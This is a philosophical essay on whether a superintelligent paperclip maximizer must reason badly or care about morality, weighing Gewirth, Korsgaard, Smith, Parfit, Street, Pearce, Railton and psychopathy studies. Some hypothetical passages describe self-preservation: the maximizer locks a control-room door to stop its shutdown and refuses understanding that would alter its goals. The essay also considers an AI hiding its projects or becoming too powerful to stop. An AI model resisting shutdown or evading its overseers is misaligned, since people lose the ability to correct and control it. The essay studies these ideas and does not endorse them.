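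Taylor also uses the story of the aliens to support her own argument. An agent's choices depend on probability multiplied by value, so one can move a factor from one to the other. If an agent doubles the relative weight it gives to worlds where steel is cheap and halves the value of every outcome in those worlds, all its choices stay the same. Yudkowsky's story works in the same way, she says, since in it we imagine an odd belief about payment in place of an odd desire. But beliefs change as people learn more, so if beliefs can stand in for values, she argues, we should expect some of what we call values to change as well.

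We can't always tell from behaviour alone where an agent's beliefs end and its values begin. But this doesn't mean that every value will drift, because redescribing an agent doesn't change what it does. The argument from ontology is stronger, although people working for the aliens would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip. Their position is easier in one respect, because there is a fact about what the aliens will pay for, and they can try to find it out. An agent that simply wants paperclips may have no one to ask. This is a problem for strong orthogonality unless the vagueness of "paperclip" counts as part of the difficulty of the goal.

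None of this would make the maximizer kind, and Taylor says that obliqueness does not imply that superintelligent systems are necessarily morally good. She comes closest to moral convergence when she observes that thinking leads people to notice symmetries and adjust their values to them. Some people, for instance, come to think that it doesn't matter whether they are made of the same atoms as before. Arguments for treating everyone's interests alike also appeal to symmetry. But a maximizer can respect symmetry by counting a paperclip on Mars the same as one on Earth.

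*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer may be possible but argues that competition would eliminate it. An agent devoted to paperclips must keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of its latest physics and must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have these burdens and would tend to win. The post therefore predicts that long-run selection will favour "intelligence optimization itself".

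The post's argument is about which agents survive, while strong orthogonality is about whether an agent needs a defect to have a given goal. Even as a claim about survival, the argument depends on the agent having rivals. The post's strongest objection to itself is that one agent with a crude goal could win early and suppress all competition. It replies that staying in control would still require intelligence. That is true, but a maximizer could maintain that intelligence in order to make paperclips. One reader adds that ants do very well without being clever. The post also says it is not claiming that agents would converge on human morality, and its argument would put kind agents at the same disadvantage as the maximizer, because "person" and "suffering" are no easier to translate into physics than "paperclip".

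Two other LessWrong posts raise narrower objections. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that Hume's distinction protects an agent's final goal but doubts that it protects how the agent pursues it. If that doubt is right, a maximizer might avoid some methods and still want only paperclips. An objection on the page of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* is that some goals are too complex for a simple mind's model of the world. This is true, and Bostrom allowed for it from the start, but it doesn't rule out a highly intelligent agent with a simple goal.

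### Where could the flaw be?

Someone who infers from universalist internalism that there must be a flaw in the argument still has to say where it is. In the example of the two plans, she would have to say which number would change if the maximizer understood right and wrong. The 80% chance, the 1,000 paperclips and the ten lives would stay the same, because the life-saver accepts the same forecasts. If the maximizer's score for saving a life would change, she has to explain what in the agent would change it, since calculating a plan's consequences does not. Repeating that moral knowledge motivates every agent would assume the point in dispute.

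She could instead argue that the maximizer could never have made such good forecasts. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that an agent may be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. If so, the flaw would be the assumption that the two agents can share their forecasts, and a maximizer without that sense would be worse than a kind agent at predicting what people will do.

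## Is the paperclip maximizer itself reasoning badly?

Even if an engineer could build a paperclip maximizer, the machine might still be making a mistake about what to do. Several philosophers have described errors of practical reasoning that seem to fit it. Such an error might violate the maximizer's own standards, in which case it would have to correct the error to have accurate beliefs, consistent preferences or more paperclips. If the error violates only our standards, the maximizer could understand the criticism perfectly and still have no reason, by its own standards, to change.

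### Hume's two tests

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may depend on a false belief about what exists, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. A boy who wants to leave the house because he thinks there is a ghost in the attic is unreasonable in the first way. Even then, Hume thought the fault really lay in the belief. He saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

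The maximizer passes both tests, since its desire for paperclips doesn't depend on a false belief and it is excellent at choosing means. Anyone who accuses it of reasoning badly therefore needs a more demanding account of reason than Hume's. Armstrong calls orthogonality a narrower analogue of Hume's thesis because it concerns intelligence and final goals, whereas Hume wrote about reason and morality.

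It is even harder to accuse Yudkowsky's preferred version of the maximizer of reasoning badly, because it asks only factual questions about paperclips and so never disagrees with us about value. Even when it considers rewriting its own program, it asks how many paperclips the new code would produce, not whether the new code would be better justified.

Such an agent has no beliefs about what it ought to do, so it has no false ones. It could still be at fault for never asking the question. A doctor who never asks about allergies is at fault even if everything she believes about her patient is true, because the omission defeats her own aim of curing people. To fault the maximizer in the same way, a critic must show that its aims, or the mere fact that it acts, commit it to asking what it ought to do.

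### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, restates an argument from his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. He claims that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, accept that all other agents have rights to freedom and well-being. By freedom he means control of one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice, and well-being covers the other conditions that acting requires, starting with being alive. Each agent goes through the argument in the first person:

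1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good by whatever standards I have.
2. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. Suppose I deny that I have a right to them.
4. Then I must deny that other people ought to refrain from taking them away.
5. So I must accept that other people may take them away.
6. So I must accept that I may go without them, which contradicts step 2.
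7. Therefore I must accept that I have a right to freedom and well-being.
8. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

Gewirth calls the right in step 7 a prudential right. I claim it because I need it for my own purposes, and concern for other people enters only at step 8. He calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the rights of those they affect as well as their own. On this account, the maximizer's mistake is a failure to generalize. It demands that others leave its working parts alone because it needs them, but does not accept the same demand from us.

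The philosopher Martin Golding objected that a prudent amoralist can refuse to take step 4. Someone who declines to claim a right need not assert that others are free to harm him. He can avoid talking about rights at all, and then the contradiction never arises. Gewirth had already raised this objection in his book. He agrees that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without concepts such as "ought" and "right", but he thinks no agent can.

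Gewirth's proof begins by supposing that the amoralist will die unless he does X, and that he knows doing X will save him. Gewirth says the amoralist must then accept "I ought to do X", unless he lacks minimal rationality or normal motivation. It follows that he ought to be free to do X, and that others ought not to stop him or interfere with his basic well-being.

Suppose an engineer is about to cut the maximizer's power, and the maximizer can survive only by locking the control room door. It can accept a factual statement in place of each statement that Gewirth derives.

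| What Gewirth says the agent must accept | What the maximizer can believe instead |
|---|---|
| I ought to lock the door. | Locking the door will lead to more paperclips. |
| I ought to be free to lock the door. | My being free to lock it will lead to more paperclips. |
| Others ought not to stop me. | There will be more paperclips if others don't stop me. |
| Others ought not to interfere with my basic well-being. | There will be more paperclips if others leave my working parts alone. |
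| Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. | Agents generally achieve more of their purposes when others leave them alone. |

The beliefs on the right are enough to explain everything the maximizer does to save itself, and they give nobody any duties. The maximizer can accept the last one about every agent without gaining a motive to spare us, because our achieving our purposes doesn't add any paperclips. Gewirth rules out this translation, saying that the "must" in step 2 is prescriptive and "not merely a dispassionate means-end locution". That seems true of how people regard their needs, since they resent a thief as well as regretting the loss, but a machine that only forecasts the effects of losing power would protect its power supply just as well.

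Even an agent that claims rights for itself may not have to take step 8. A critical study of Gewirth's book, also titled *Reason and Morality*, objects that the step depends on a controversial understanding of reasons for action. On a rival understanding, each agent's needs give reasons only to that agent, just as a chess player has a reason to win but no reason to let her opponent win. An agent can apply that rule to everyone without contradicting itself.

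The logic of Gewirth's argument is better supported than its premises. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated the argument into a formal language and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They fixed some minor problems and report that the corrected argument is valid. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the steps of the checked proof correspond directly to steps in Gewirth's own reasoning, which makes it harder to dismiss his argument as a simple logical mistake. But a valid argument commits people to its conclusion only if they accept its premises, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they are not trying to defend Gewirth's theory. They say his steps are necessary because of what notions such as purposeful action, obligation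 and rights mean. An agent that never applies the notions of obligation and rights to itself can agree that the proof is valid and keep making paperclips.

### Kornai's attempt to bind machines with a proof

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hoped to turn Gewirth's argument into a guarantee that advanced AI would not destroy humanity. He compares such a guarantee to the geometric theorem that no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or utility function. Kornai says that if someone could make Gewirth's argument just as rigorous, it would "actually trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for every AI able to understand it.

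The comparison with geometry fails in an important respect, because a machine that sets out to violate our rights may well succeed, while one that tries to square the circle will fail whether or not it knows the theorem. Gewirth's proof could show at most that the machine contradicts itself when it violates our rights. Kornai admits that this penalty is "relatively mild", since people live with contradictions all the time.

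He also worries that an AI might not recognize us as agents with purposes. People once thought that goldfish remember only the last three seconds. If that were true, he says, we would not need to value their freedom and well-being. A much more capable machine might see us the same way. It could then accept Gewirth's principle and still not apply it to us.

Kornai also says that Gewirth's argument applies only to agents that choose their goals voluntarily. He calls something that goes through exactly the same steps without having chosen its goal an instrument. Observers may find it very hard to tell the two apart by their behaviour. If the maximizer is an instrument, the argument does not apply to it, so it isn't contradicting itself, even though it would do everything that a self-contradicting agent would do.

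### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that reflective beings cannot simply act on their desires. When they notice a desire, they have to decide whether to treat it as a reason, and they decide by appeal to some conception of who they are, such as a mother, a citizen or a friend. Nobody has to occupy any particular role, but a reflective being needs some such conception to have any reasons at all. Korsgaard calls being this kind of creature our humanity.

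She concludes that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, because her other values depend on it. She adds that reasons are public, so if I recognize my humanity as a source of reasons, I can't disregard yours. The maximizer would therefore have failed to trace the value of paperclips back to its own capacity to choose, and failed to recognize the same capacity in us.

The maximizer does examine itself, perhaps far more accurately than people do. It looks at how each part of its program affects the supply of paperclips. It will find that its capacity to choose is very useful, and will protect it as it protects its furnaces. Korsgaard's argument requires the maximizer to value that capacity for its own sake, but it can pursue more paperclips without doing so.

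If the maximizer did ask what makes paperclips worth making, it could answer that they are valuable in themselves, regardless of who chooses them. Korsgaard rejects answers of this kind because she thinks things have value only in relation to beings who value them. But some moral realists say the same about happiness or beauty. An opponent would first have to refute that sort of realism, and a universalist internalist who is a realist herself may not want to.

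A Kantian might reply that even the maximizer must at least think that it ought to take the best means to its end. But it need not think this, just as a chess program chooses the move with the highest score without judging that it ought to. If a fault makes the program choose a worse move, we can call that an error by its own standard, because it will lose more games. The maximizer makes the same kind of error whenever it overlooks a better way to produce paperclips, but this gives it no standard for assessing paperclips as an end.

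In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that following Kant's moral principle is part of what it is to act at all. She could therefore deny that the maximizer is fully an agent. David Enoch answers arguments of this kind by imagining a "shmagent", which is like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim supposedly makes something an agent. Telling a shmagent that it is not really acting gives it no reason to start. Defenders of Korsgaard's approach respond that anyone who asks for a reason is already taking part in agency and cannot ask from outside it. That is a good reply to a philosopher who asks why she should be an agent, but it does not apply to the maximizer, which never asks.

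### Smith on what fully rational agents would want

The philosopher Michael Smith connects reason and desire differently. According to *The Moral Problem* (1994), what I have reason to do is whatever I would want myself to do if I were fully rational. I would then have all the relevant true beliefs, no relevant false ones, and a coherent and unified set of desires. For example, someone who wants to help poor people in her own street but not in the next one might find that a more general desire to help poor people makes better sense of the desire she already has.

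Smith claims that all fully rational agents would come to want the same things done in the same circumstances. His evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement when people reason openly and carefully. He cites slavery and women's rights as issues on which argument helped to resolve deep disagreements.

Smith doesn't reject Hume's theory of motivation, and Bostrom cites a 1987 paper by Smith as a defence of it. On Smith's view, a person is incoherent by her own standards if she judges that her fully rational self would want her to keep a promise but has no desire to keep it. This is a form of conditional internalism, since a practically irrational person can make the judgement without being motivated by it.

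The maximizer does not have this problem unless it judges that its fully rational self would want something other than paperclips. The demand for unity doesn't help much either, because an agent with a single final desire has nothing to unify. In Smith's example, the woman already cares about some poor people, and reflection extends her concern to others. The maximizer cares about no one, so reflection has no concern to extend.

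Smith's best case for an error comes from his discussion of a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to gain wealth no matter how much it harms others. Nearly everyone disagrees, and the criminal has no good grounds for trusting his own judgement over theirs. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance because he doesn't treat their disagreement as evidence that he may be wrong. This would be a failing in a maximizer that believed it had most reason to make paperclips. But the maximizer that asks only factual questions has no such belief, so our disagreement can't be evidence that it is wrong about its reasons.

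A coherent maximizer would be evidence against Smith's claim. The moral agreement he cites occurs among human beings, who share an evolutionary history and mostly start with some concern for others. He accepts that convergence is not guaranteed, and that without it there would be no reasons of the kind our moral judgements presuppose. So he can't assume convergence in order to show that the maximizer is irrational, because he still has to show that agents like the maximizer would converge with us.

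### Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a desire could be irrational even if it rested on no false belief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man who cares in the ordinary way about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather face agony on a Tuesday than the slightest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will be his and that it will hurt just as much. Parfit holds that the preference is still irrational, because the man should treat similar pains alike and the day of the week is no reason to care less about one of them.

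Bostrom takes no position on whether the man in Parfit's example is irrational, but says he could be excellent at choosing means, and so highly intelligent. Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), calls this "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that Parfit's example convinces us because people with great skill at prediction and planning could not remain indifferent to their future selves. But he says he has no idea whether anyone could build a superintelligent machine with this indifference.

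Danaher's suspicion is right in one version of the case, where Parfit's man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays and cares about his pain like anyone else once Tuesday arrives. Suppose he is due for a slightly painful treatment on Wednesday. On Monday he pays $10 to swap it for an agonizing one on Tuesday. As soon as Tuesday begins, he pays another $10 to switch back. He ends up with the original treatment and is $20 poorer. He could pay someone on Monday to hold him to the Tuesday appointment, but on Tuesday he would pay to escape it. A good planner would want to get rid of such preferences, whether or not he thought pain was bad.

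*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a philosophical blog post, discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's distinction between this version and one in which the man's preferences don't change when Tuesday comes, so nobody could take his money by the trick just described. Street imagines that he feels a strange detachment from pain on Tuesdays, like a monk who stays calm on hot coals. She argues that once we picture him in this detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

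The post objects that Street has changed the example, since a man who feels detached from his pain may hardly be suffering. It proposes a purer test, in which he chooses between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that his detachment cannot protect him. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never really indifferent to Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, the post says, he seems as irrational as ever.

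Most people will probably share that intuition, but the man who chooses Tuesday makes no false prediction and carries out his plans as well as anyone else. We can therefore fault him only by making a judgement about what is worth caring about.

It is harder to show that the maximizer reasons badly than that the Tuesday man does. The Tuesday man cares about his pain in general, so a critic can appeal to that concern and ask why it stops on Tuesdays. The maximizer has no general concern about suffering, so it isn't making an exception to one. If it is arbitrary to want paperclips and not staples, it is also arbitrary to love one's own children more than the children next door. Parfit would say that suffering gives us reasons because of what it is like, and that bent steel does not. He may be right, but nothing in the maximizer's preferences commits it to agreeing with him.

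### Street's coherent eccentrics

Street's defence of the Tuesday man is part of a larger argument about what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. Another of these is a Caligula whom Allan Gibbard had used to test theories of rationality. He wants above all to torture people, has all the relevant facts and has no conflict among his values. Street thinks we judge such characters irrational because we imagine them as odd human beings, with other concerns that their eccentric values override. If we fill in their psychology properly, we find creatures that are not confused, though they are very unlike us and may be dangerous.

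Street's own theory is a form of constructivism, which holds that truths about reasons come from the standpoint of beings who value things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* distinguishes Kantian versions from Humean ones such as Street's. Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks that valuing anything commits us to morality, while Street thinks it commits us to very little and that our reasons depend on the particular values we happen to start with. If Street is right, a paperclip maximizer with coherent values has most reason to make paperclips.

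Street's theory goes further than Yudkowsky's account, on which the maximizer asks only factual questions. He claims only that wanting paperclips is enough for the machine to make them, not that it has a reason to. A moral realist can accept this and add that the machine is ignoring excellent reasons to stop. But a universalist internalist cannot adopt Street's theory without giving up her own position, because on that theory there may be no single moral truth for every being to understand.

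### Pearce on knowing what agony is like

The British philosopher David Pearce, who argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks the maximizer is ignorant. It may know all of physics and predict exactly how people in pain will behave, but if it has never felt pain, it doesn't know what agony is like. Pearce holds that agony is bad in itself and that nobody can feel it without wanting it to stop. He also thinks that caring more about our own pain reflects an illusion of perspective. A mind with what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence would understand every sufferer's experience from the inside, and would no more hurt us than we would hold a hand in a fire. As a partial example, he cites mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies.

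Pearce's comes closest of these accounts to describing an error that Hume could have recognized, because in Pearce's view the maximizer is missing something about the world. Some philosophers deny that what an experience feels like is a fact beyond the physical ones, but suppose it is. The maximizer still wants knowledge only to make paperclips. If a model of our nervous systems predicts our behaviour as well as knowing how pain feels would, never having felt pain makes the maximizer no worse at making paperclips.

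If we remedied the maximizer's ignorance by letting it feel agony, it might want its own agony to stop without wanting ours to stop. A torturer has felt pain himself, and he uses what he knows about it to hurt his victim. Pearce can reply that the torturer does not fully understand his victim's pain, because he does not feel it as he feels his own.

But if fully understanding a pain requires feeling it as one's own, giving the maximizer this understanding also gives it a new motive. We would have changed what it wants without showing that its old desire involved a mistake. A maximizer that foresaw the change would refuse the understanding, just as Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him a murderer. The refusal would be sound planning by the maximizer's own standards, though Pearce could call it wilful ignorance.

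### Does the error cost the maximizer anything?

Anyone who still thinks the maximizer is reasoning badly has to say whether the error makes it less capable. If it does, we can test the claim. We can easily detect the error of the Tuesday man who changes his mind at midnight, because he ends up $20 poorer with nothing in return, and an observer can see that without a theory of value. Pearce's claim would also become testable if he said that no machine could predict suffering creatures accurately without sharing their feelings. A fair test would compare the maximizer with an equally well-equipped machine that makes paperclips for pay. People might fight any machine that threatened them, and the resulting losses would be due to the project rather than to bad reasoning.

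Kornai hopes for a theorem that no system of logic can prove more than another unless it also proves Gewirth's conclusion. Machines that rejected the conclusion would then be weaker reasoners, and machines that respected our rights would have an advantage over them. He calls these remarks speculative and offers no such theorem. Even if someone proved it, a maximizer might also prove Gewirth's conclusion and use it to predict how moral agents behave. To show that the maximizer must be a weaker reasoner, Kornai would also need to show that no machine can prove the conclusion without acting on it.

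If the error does the maximizer no harm, it resembles that of the man whose indifference to Tuesdays never changes. Parfit may be right that such a man fails to respond to a real reason, and a realist may say the same of the maximizer. That failure could matter a great deal to whether anyone should build one. But the maximizer would invent the same alloys, win the same negotiations and build the same factories as it would if its reasoning were flawless, so calling it defective would not change any forecast of what it can do.

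## Would failing to see moral truth make an agent less capable?

A universalist internalist thinks that a maximizer with no moral motive has failed to understand what is right. She can make this claim testable by adding that the failure makes the agent worse at predicting, planning or achieving things. Arguments for this addition are based on how minds learn, the need to predict human beings, and a comparison between moral and mathematical knowledge.

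### Learning from other people

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that people learn about ethics in much the same way they learn about everything else. An infant watches, forms expectations and corrects them when they prove wrong. The most important things around her are people, so she soon begins to model what they want and believe. By the end of her first year, she can use clues from the situation to tell whether someone acted on purpose. This helps her predict what the person will do next, decide whether to learn from him, and tell an accident from an unkind act.

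Railton adds that an infant has to trust before she has evidence that trust is safe. She would never learn anything if she refused to rely on her eyes, or on the people around her, until she had proof that they were reliable. Two-year-olds are reportedly no better than chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but they will join other people in a shared task and split the rewards without prompting, which even adult chimpanzees do not do. Railton thinks language and culture depend on this willingness to cooperate.

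He therefore suggests there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations. If so, an engineer could not easily remove a machine's sensitivity to ethics without seriously damaging its general intelligence.

Some of Railton's evidence comes from informal polls of his students. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60% and 70% of the students say you shouldn't beckon. In another case, you can save the five by waving them off the track, but another man will see you wave and step into the trolley's path. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. One man dies to save five in both cases, but most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning and no less for waving. Railton explains that the students imagine what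 kind of person would do each thing, using the same model of human character that they use to predict behaviour.

If Railton is right, good moral judgement requires a good model of people. The internalist needs the reverse to be true, that a good model of people requires good moral judgement. A surgeon has to know anatomy, but an anatomist can know it just as well without wanting to heal anyone. Railton describes a machine that models other people's goals and also gives those goals weight for their own sake in its decisions. The maximizer needs only the model, which belongs among a machine's forecasts, P, in the expected-utility rule, while the weight belongs among its values, U.

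Railton's argument from cooperation gives the internalist more support. He grants that a manipulative person can do well by exploiting people who trust each other, but thinks that a society of manipulators would learn much less than a trusting one. Self-driving cars that pool their data, for example, will learn to drive more safely than cars that each keep it for their own advantage. But cars could pool their data without caring about pedestrians, and a thousand copies of the maximizer would have good reason to be honest with one another, because they would all want the same paperclips. Railton speculates that superintelligent machines should see that humans are "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", but this would protect us only as long as we remained more valuable to them as partners.

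Dung points out that Railton's claim is about what will tend to happen when minds learn socially. Railton doesn't say a superintelligence must be moral, and weak orthogonality could be true even if nearly every capable mind turned out to be kind.

### Predicting people who care about right and wrong

Bostrom's defence of orthogonality allows the maximizer to lack the ability to understand moral facts while remaining a superb planner. This is harder to accept when its plans involve people. People would try hard to stop it from turning the world into paperclips, so it would have to predict what they would do, which depends partly on what they think is right. If people's moral beliefs reflect moral truths, a machine that learned enough to predict people would learn those truths too. If those truths motivate any agent that knows them, the machine would then begin to care about people.

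Even if this argument succeeds, it covers only some situations. A machine would not need to predict people if its project were too small for anyone to notice or too remote for anyone to discover in time, or if the machine were too powerful for people to stop. Hiding a large project would require a good understanding of people, so extreme power is the most important exception.

The argument is weakest where it moves from people's moral beliefs to moral truths. Suppose the maximizer runs a steelworks and wants to know whether the workers will strike if it sacks a man who was injured on the job. It needs to know whether they would think this unfair and how angry they would be, but not whether the sacking really would be unfair. People's moral beliefs are just as useful for predicting their actions when those beliefs are false, which is why a historian can make sense of an inquisitor's actions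 without sharing his view of heresy.

An internalist can reply that people sometimes change their moral opinions by reasoning. Perhaps nobody in 1700 could have predicted how many people would turn against slavery unless they saw what was wrong with it. But a chess player can work out her opponent's best move without wanting him to win, and the maximizer could work out where our moral reasoning leads in the same way. If this amounts to knowing the moral truth, as a realist might say, the internalist still has to show that the knowledge would give the maximizer a new motive.

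### Moral truths and mathematical truths

The maximizer needs calculus to design its factories, and it will presumably know that there are no married bachelors. It can't learn either by observation alone. Many realists think that instruments can't detect moral truths either. If general reasoning can discover such truths in mathematics, it should be able to discover them in ethics, and it would be strange for a machine to surpass every mathematician and still not realize that agony is bad.

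The comparison with mathematics is a good reply to anyone who says that we can't know moral truths because we can't observe them. It is a weaker argument that missing those truths would make an agent less capable. A mistake in arithmetic or calculus would spoil the maximizer's factories, but a mistaken moral view of agony would not. Mathematicians can also expose an error by deriving a contradiction from it, whereas a false moral view can be consistent. If several incompatible moral outlooks are equally coherent, careful reasoning may refine each of them without leading everyone to the true one.

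A machine may also be able to find a truth but have no reason to look for it. A maximizer might never think about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, because the answer wouldn't help it make paperclips. That would not make it a poor mathematician. We could test its mathematical ability by offering it steel for paperclips in return for good work on the problem, and we could test its ability in ethics the same way.

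Success in mathematics can't be evidence that recognizing moral truths motivates an agent. Nobody acquires a new desire by learning that 91 is 7 × 13, and the internalist believes that moral truths differ from mathematical ones in this respect.

### Dung's reply

All these arguments are mainly about what the maximizer would know. Dung replies that orthogonality is about goals, and even perfect moral reasoning might not change them. A superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but it would normally have no motive to change it, just as Gandhi has no motive to take the pill he is offered.

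People do seem to change their final goals when they reflect, and Dung has two answers. The first is that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection does not remove. This isn't very convincing, because it would make friendship and justice mere means to satisfying those drives. The second is that machines may differ from humans, since a machine's goals may come from a training process that is independent of its reasoning.

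According to Dung, refuting orthogonality requires showing that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. Showing that intelligence brings moral knowledge is not enough, because the universalist internalist must still defend the premise that this knowledge motivates whoever has it, and evidence about capability doesn't help with that. Suppose the maximizer answers every moral question correctly and predicts everyone's reactions. If the internalist agrees that it knows what is right, she must explain why it is unmoved. If she says that it doesn't truly understand, then its lack of understanding has not affected its performance, so it is no less capable.

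She can avoid this choice only by denying that an unmoved agent could perform so well. That is an empirical claim, at least about the minds we can study. Evidence about people can count against universalist internalism more easily than for it, because a single person who fully understood what was right and felt no motivation would refute it. Even if many psychopaths had poor judgement, that would show nothing about minds built differently from ours.

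### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and empathy, and often impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, used 21 moral dilemmas to compare 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 healthy men. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

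All three groups were less willing to do the personal harms, and their answers did not differ significantly (P = 0.81). The psychopaths did differ emotionally. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in theirs. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care about it. If that is correct, psychopaths have moral knowledge that does not motivate them, which makes them the counterexample to internalism that an externalist wants.

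The experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. The psychopaths approved of the harm more often than the other groups did on eight of the 11 personal dilemmas in which harming someone would benefit others, and the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points on four of those eight. With only 14 psychopaths, such gaps could easily be due to chance, but a real difference could just as easily go undetected. The men also answered the question "Would you X?", which is about what they would do, not what is right. The title of *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* states its main result, which suggests that people's answers to these two questions can differ.

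*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used sacrificial dilemmas like those above. Others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which score the reasons people give and rank appeals to universal principles above appeals to self-interest. In the table, a positive correlation means that more psychopathic people gave more unusual or less advanced answers.

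| Group of results | Independent samples | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning tests | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 means psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence against a pronounced moral deficit in psychopaths, and warn that even this figure may be too high. Only about a tenth of the participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings, so the result mostly concerns students and members of the public with varying levels of psychopathic traits.

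The dilemmas also may not measure moral knowledge at all. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, but utilitarians think it is the correct one. The scores therefore measure how far someone's answers are from most people's rather than from the moral truth. In a smaller analysis, more psychopathic people also gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17) when deciding what was morally relevant. That seems more like a difference in what they care about than a gap in what they know.

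In *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers tried to separate the two by asking some American online workers whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that more psychopathic people differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's. But knowing what society condemns is not the same as knowing what is wrong, so even someone who understood society's standards perfectly might lack the knowledge that universalist internalism is about.

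Other experiments suggest that psychopaths' moral knowledge may be incomplete in another way. Earlier studies that Cima and colleagues review found that psychopaths tend to treat breaches of convention and of morality alike, typically judging that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is as forbidden as hitting the waiter. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes experiments in which he and his collaborators showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured their automatic responses in under a second. The words triggered a negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy. This response was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality.

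Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. An internalist can welcome this, because it means psychopaths are not examples of people who fully understand morality and are unmoved by it. But an externalist can say that their moral knowledge is intact and that what they lack is a motive. The experiment measures a feeling about wrongdoing, and both sides agree that psychopaths lack it.

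### Does psychopathy make people less capable?

Railton uses psychopaths as evidence that failing to see moral truth makes an agent less capable. He says they have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans, unlike the cold masterminds of their popular image. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* similarly finds little support for the common assumption that people who tend to manipulate others are especially good at it.

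But psychopathy combines several traits. The standard checklist has one main factor for coldness and lack of remorse, and another for impulsive and antisocial behaviour. A man who can't control his impulses will plan badly whether or not he cares about other people, and wanting paperclips doesn't make a machine impulsive. Railton himself notes that manipulative people can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and can do well over the long term. In Cima's experiment, the seven psychopaths with available intelligence scores averaged 82 and the 13 other offenders averaged 93, but with so few men the difference was not significant.

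There is better evidence that such an agent would be worse at predicting other people. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, psychopaths seem to do as well as anyone at working out what others believe and intend, unless the task involves emotion. They are also worse than most people at recognizing sad and fearful expressions. So people who don't respond to others' distress may also have trouble detecting it, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument from prediction.

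This could be a peculiarity of human beings. We may recognize fear partly by feeling a trace of it ourselves, in which case someone who doesn't feel it would be worse at recognizing it. A machine might learn to recognize fear without feeling it, by training on millions of labelled photographs, just as it could learn to recognize tumours. To apply the finding to every possible mind, an internalist would have to explain why no other method could work as well.

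### Patients with damage to the frontal lobes

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain just above the eyes, can change how a person behaves while leaving general intelligence largely intact. Such patients often make disastrous decisions about work, money and relationships, yet can still say what someone ought to do. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies uses them to argue against internalism about moral beliefs. In her view, these patients show that internalism is false, unless it is weakened to fit every case, which makes it uninteresting.

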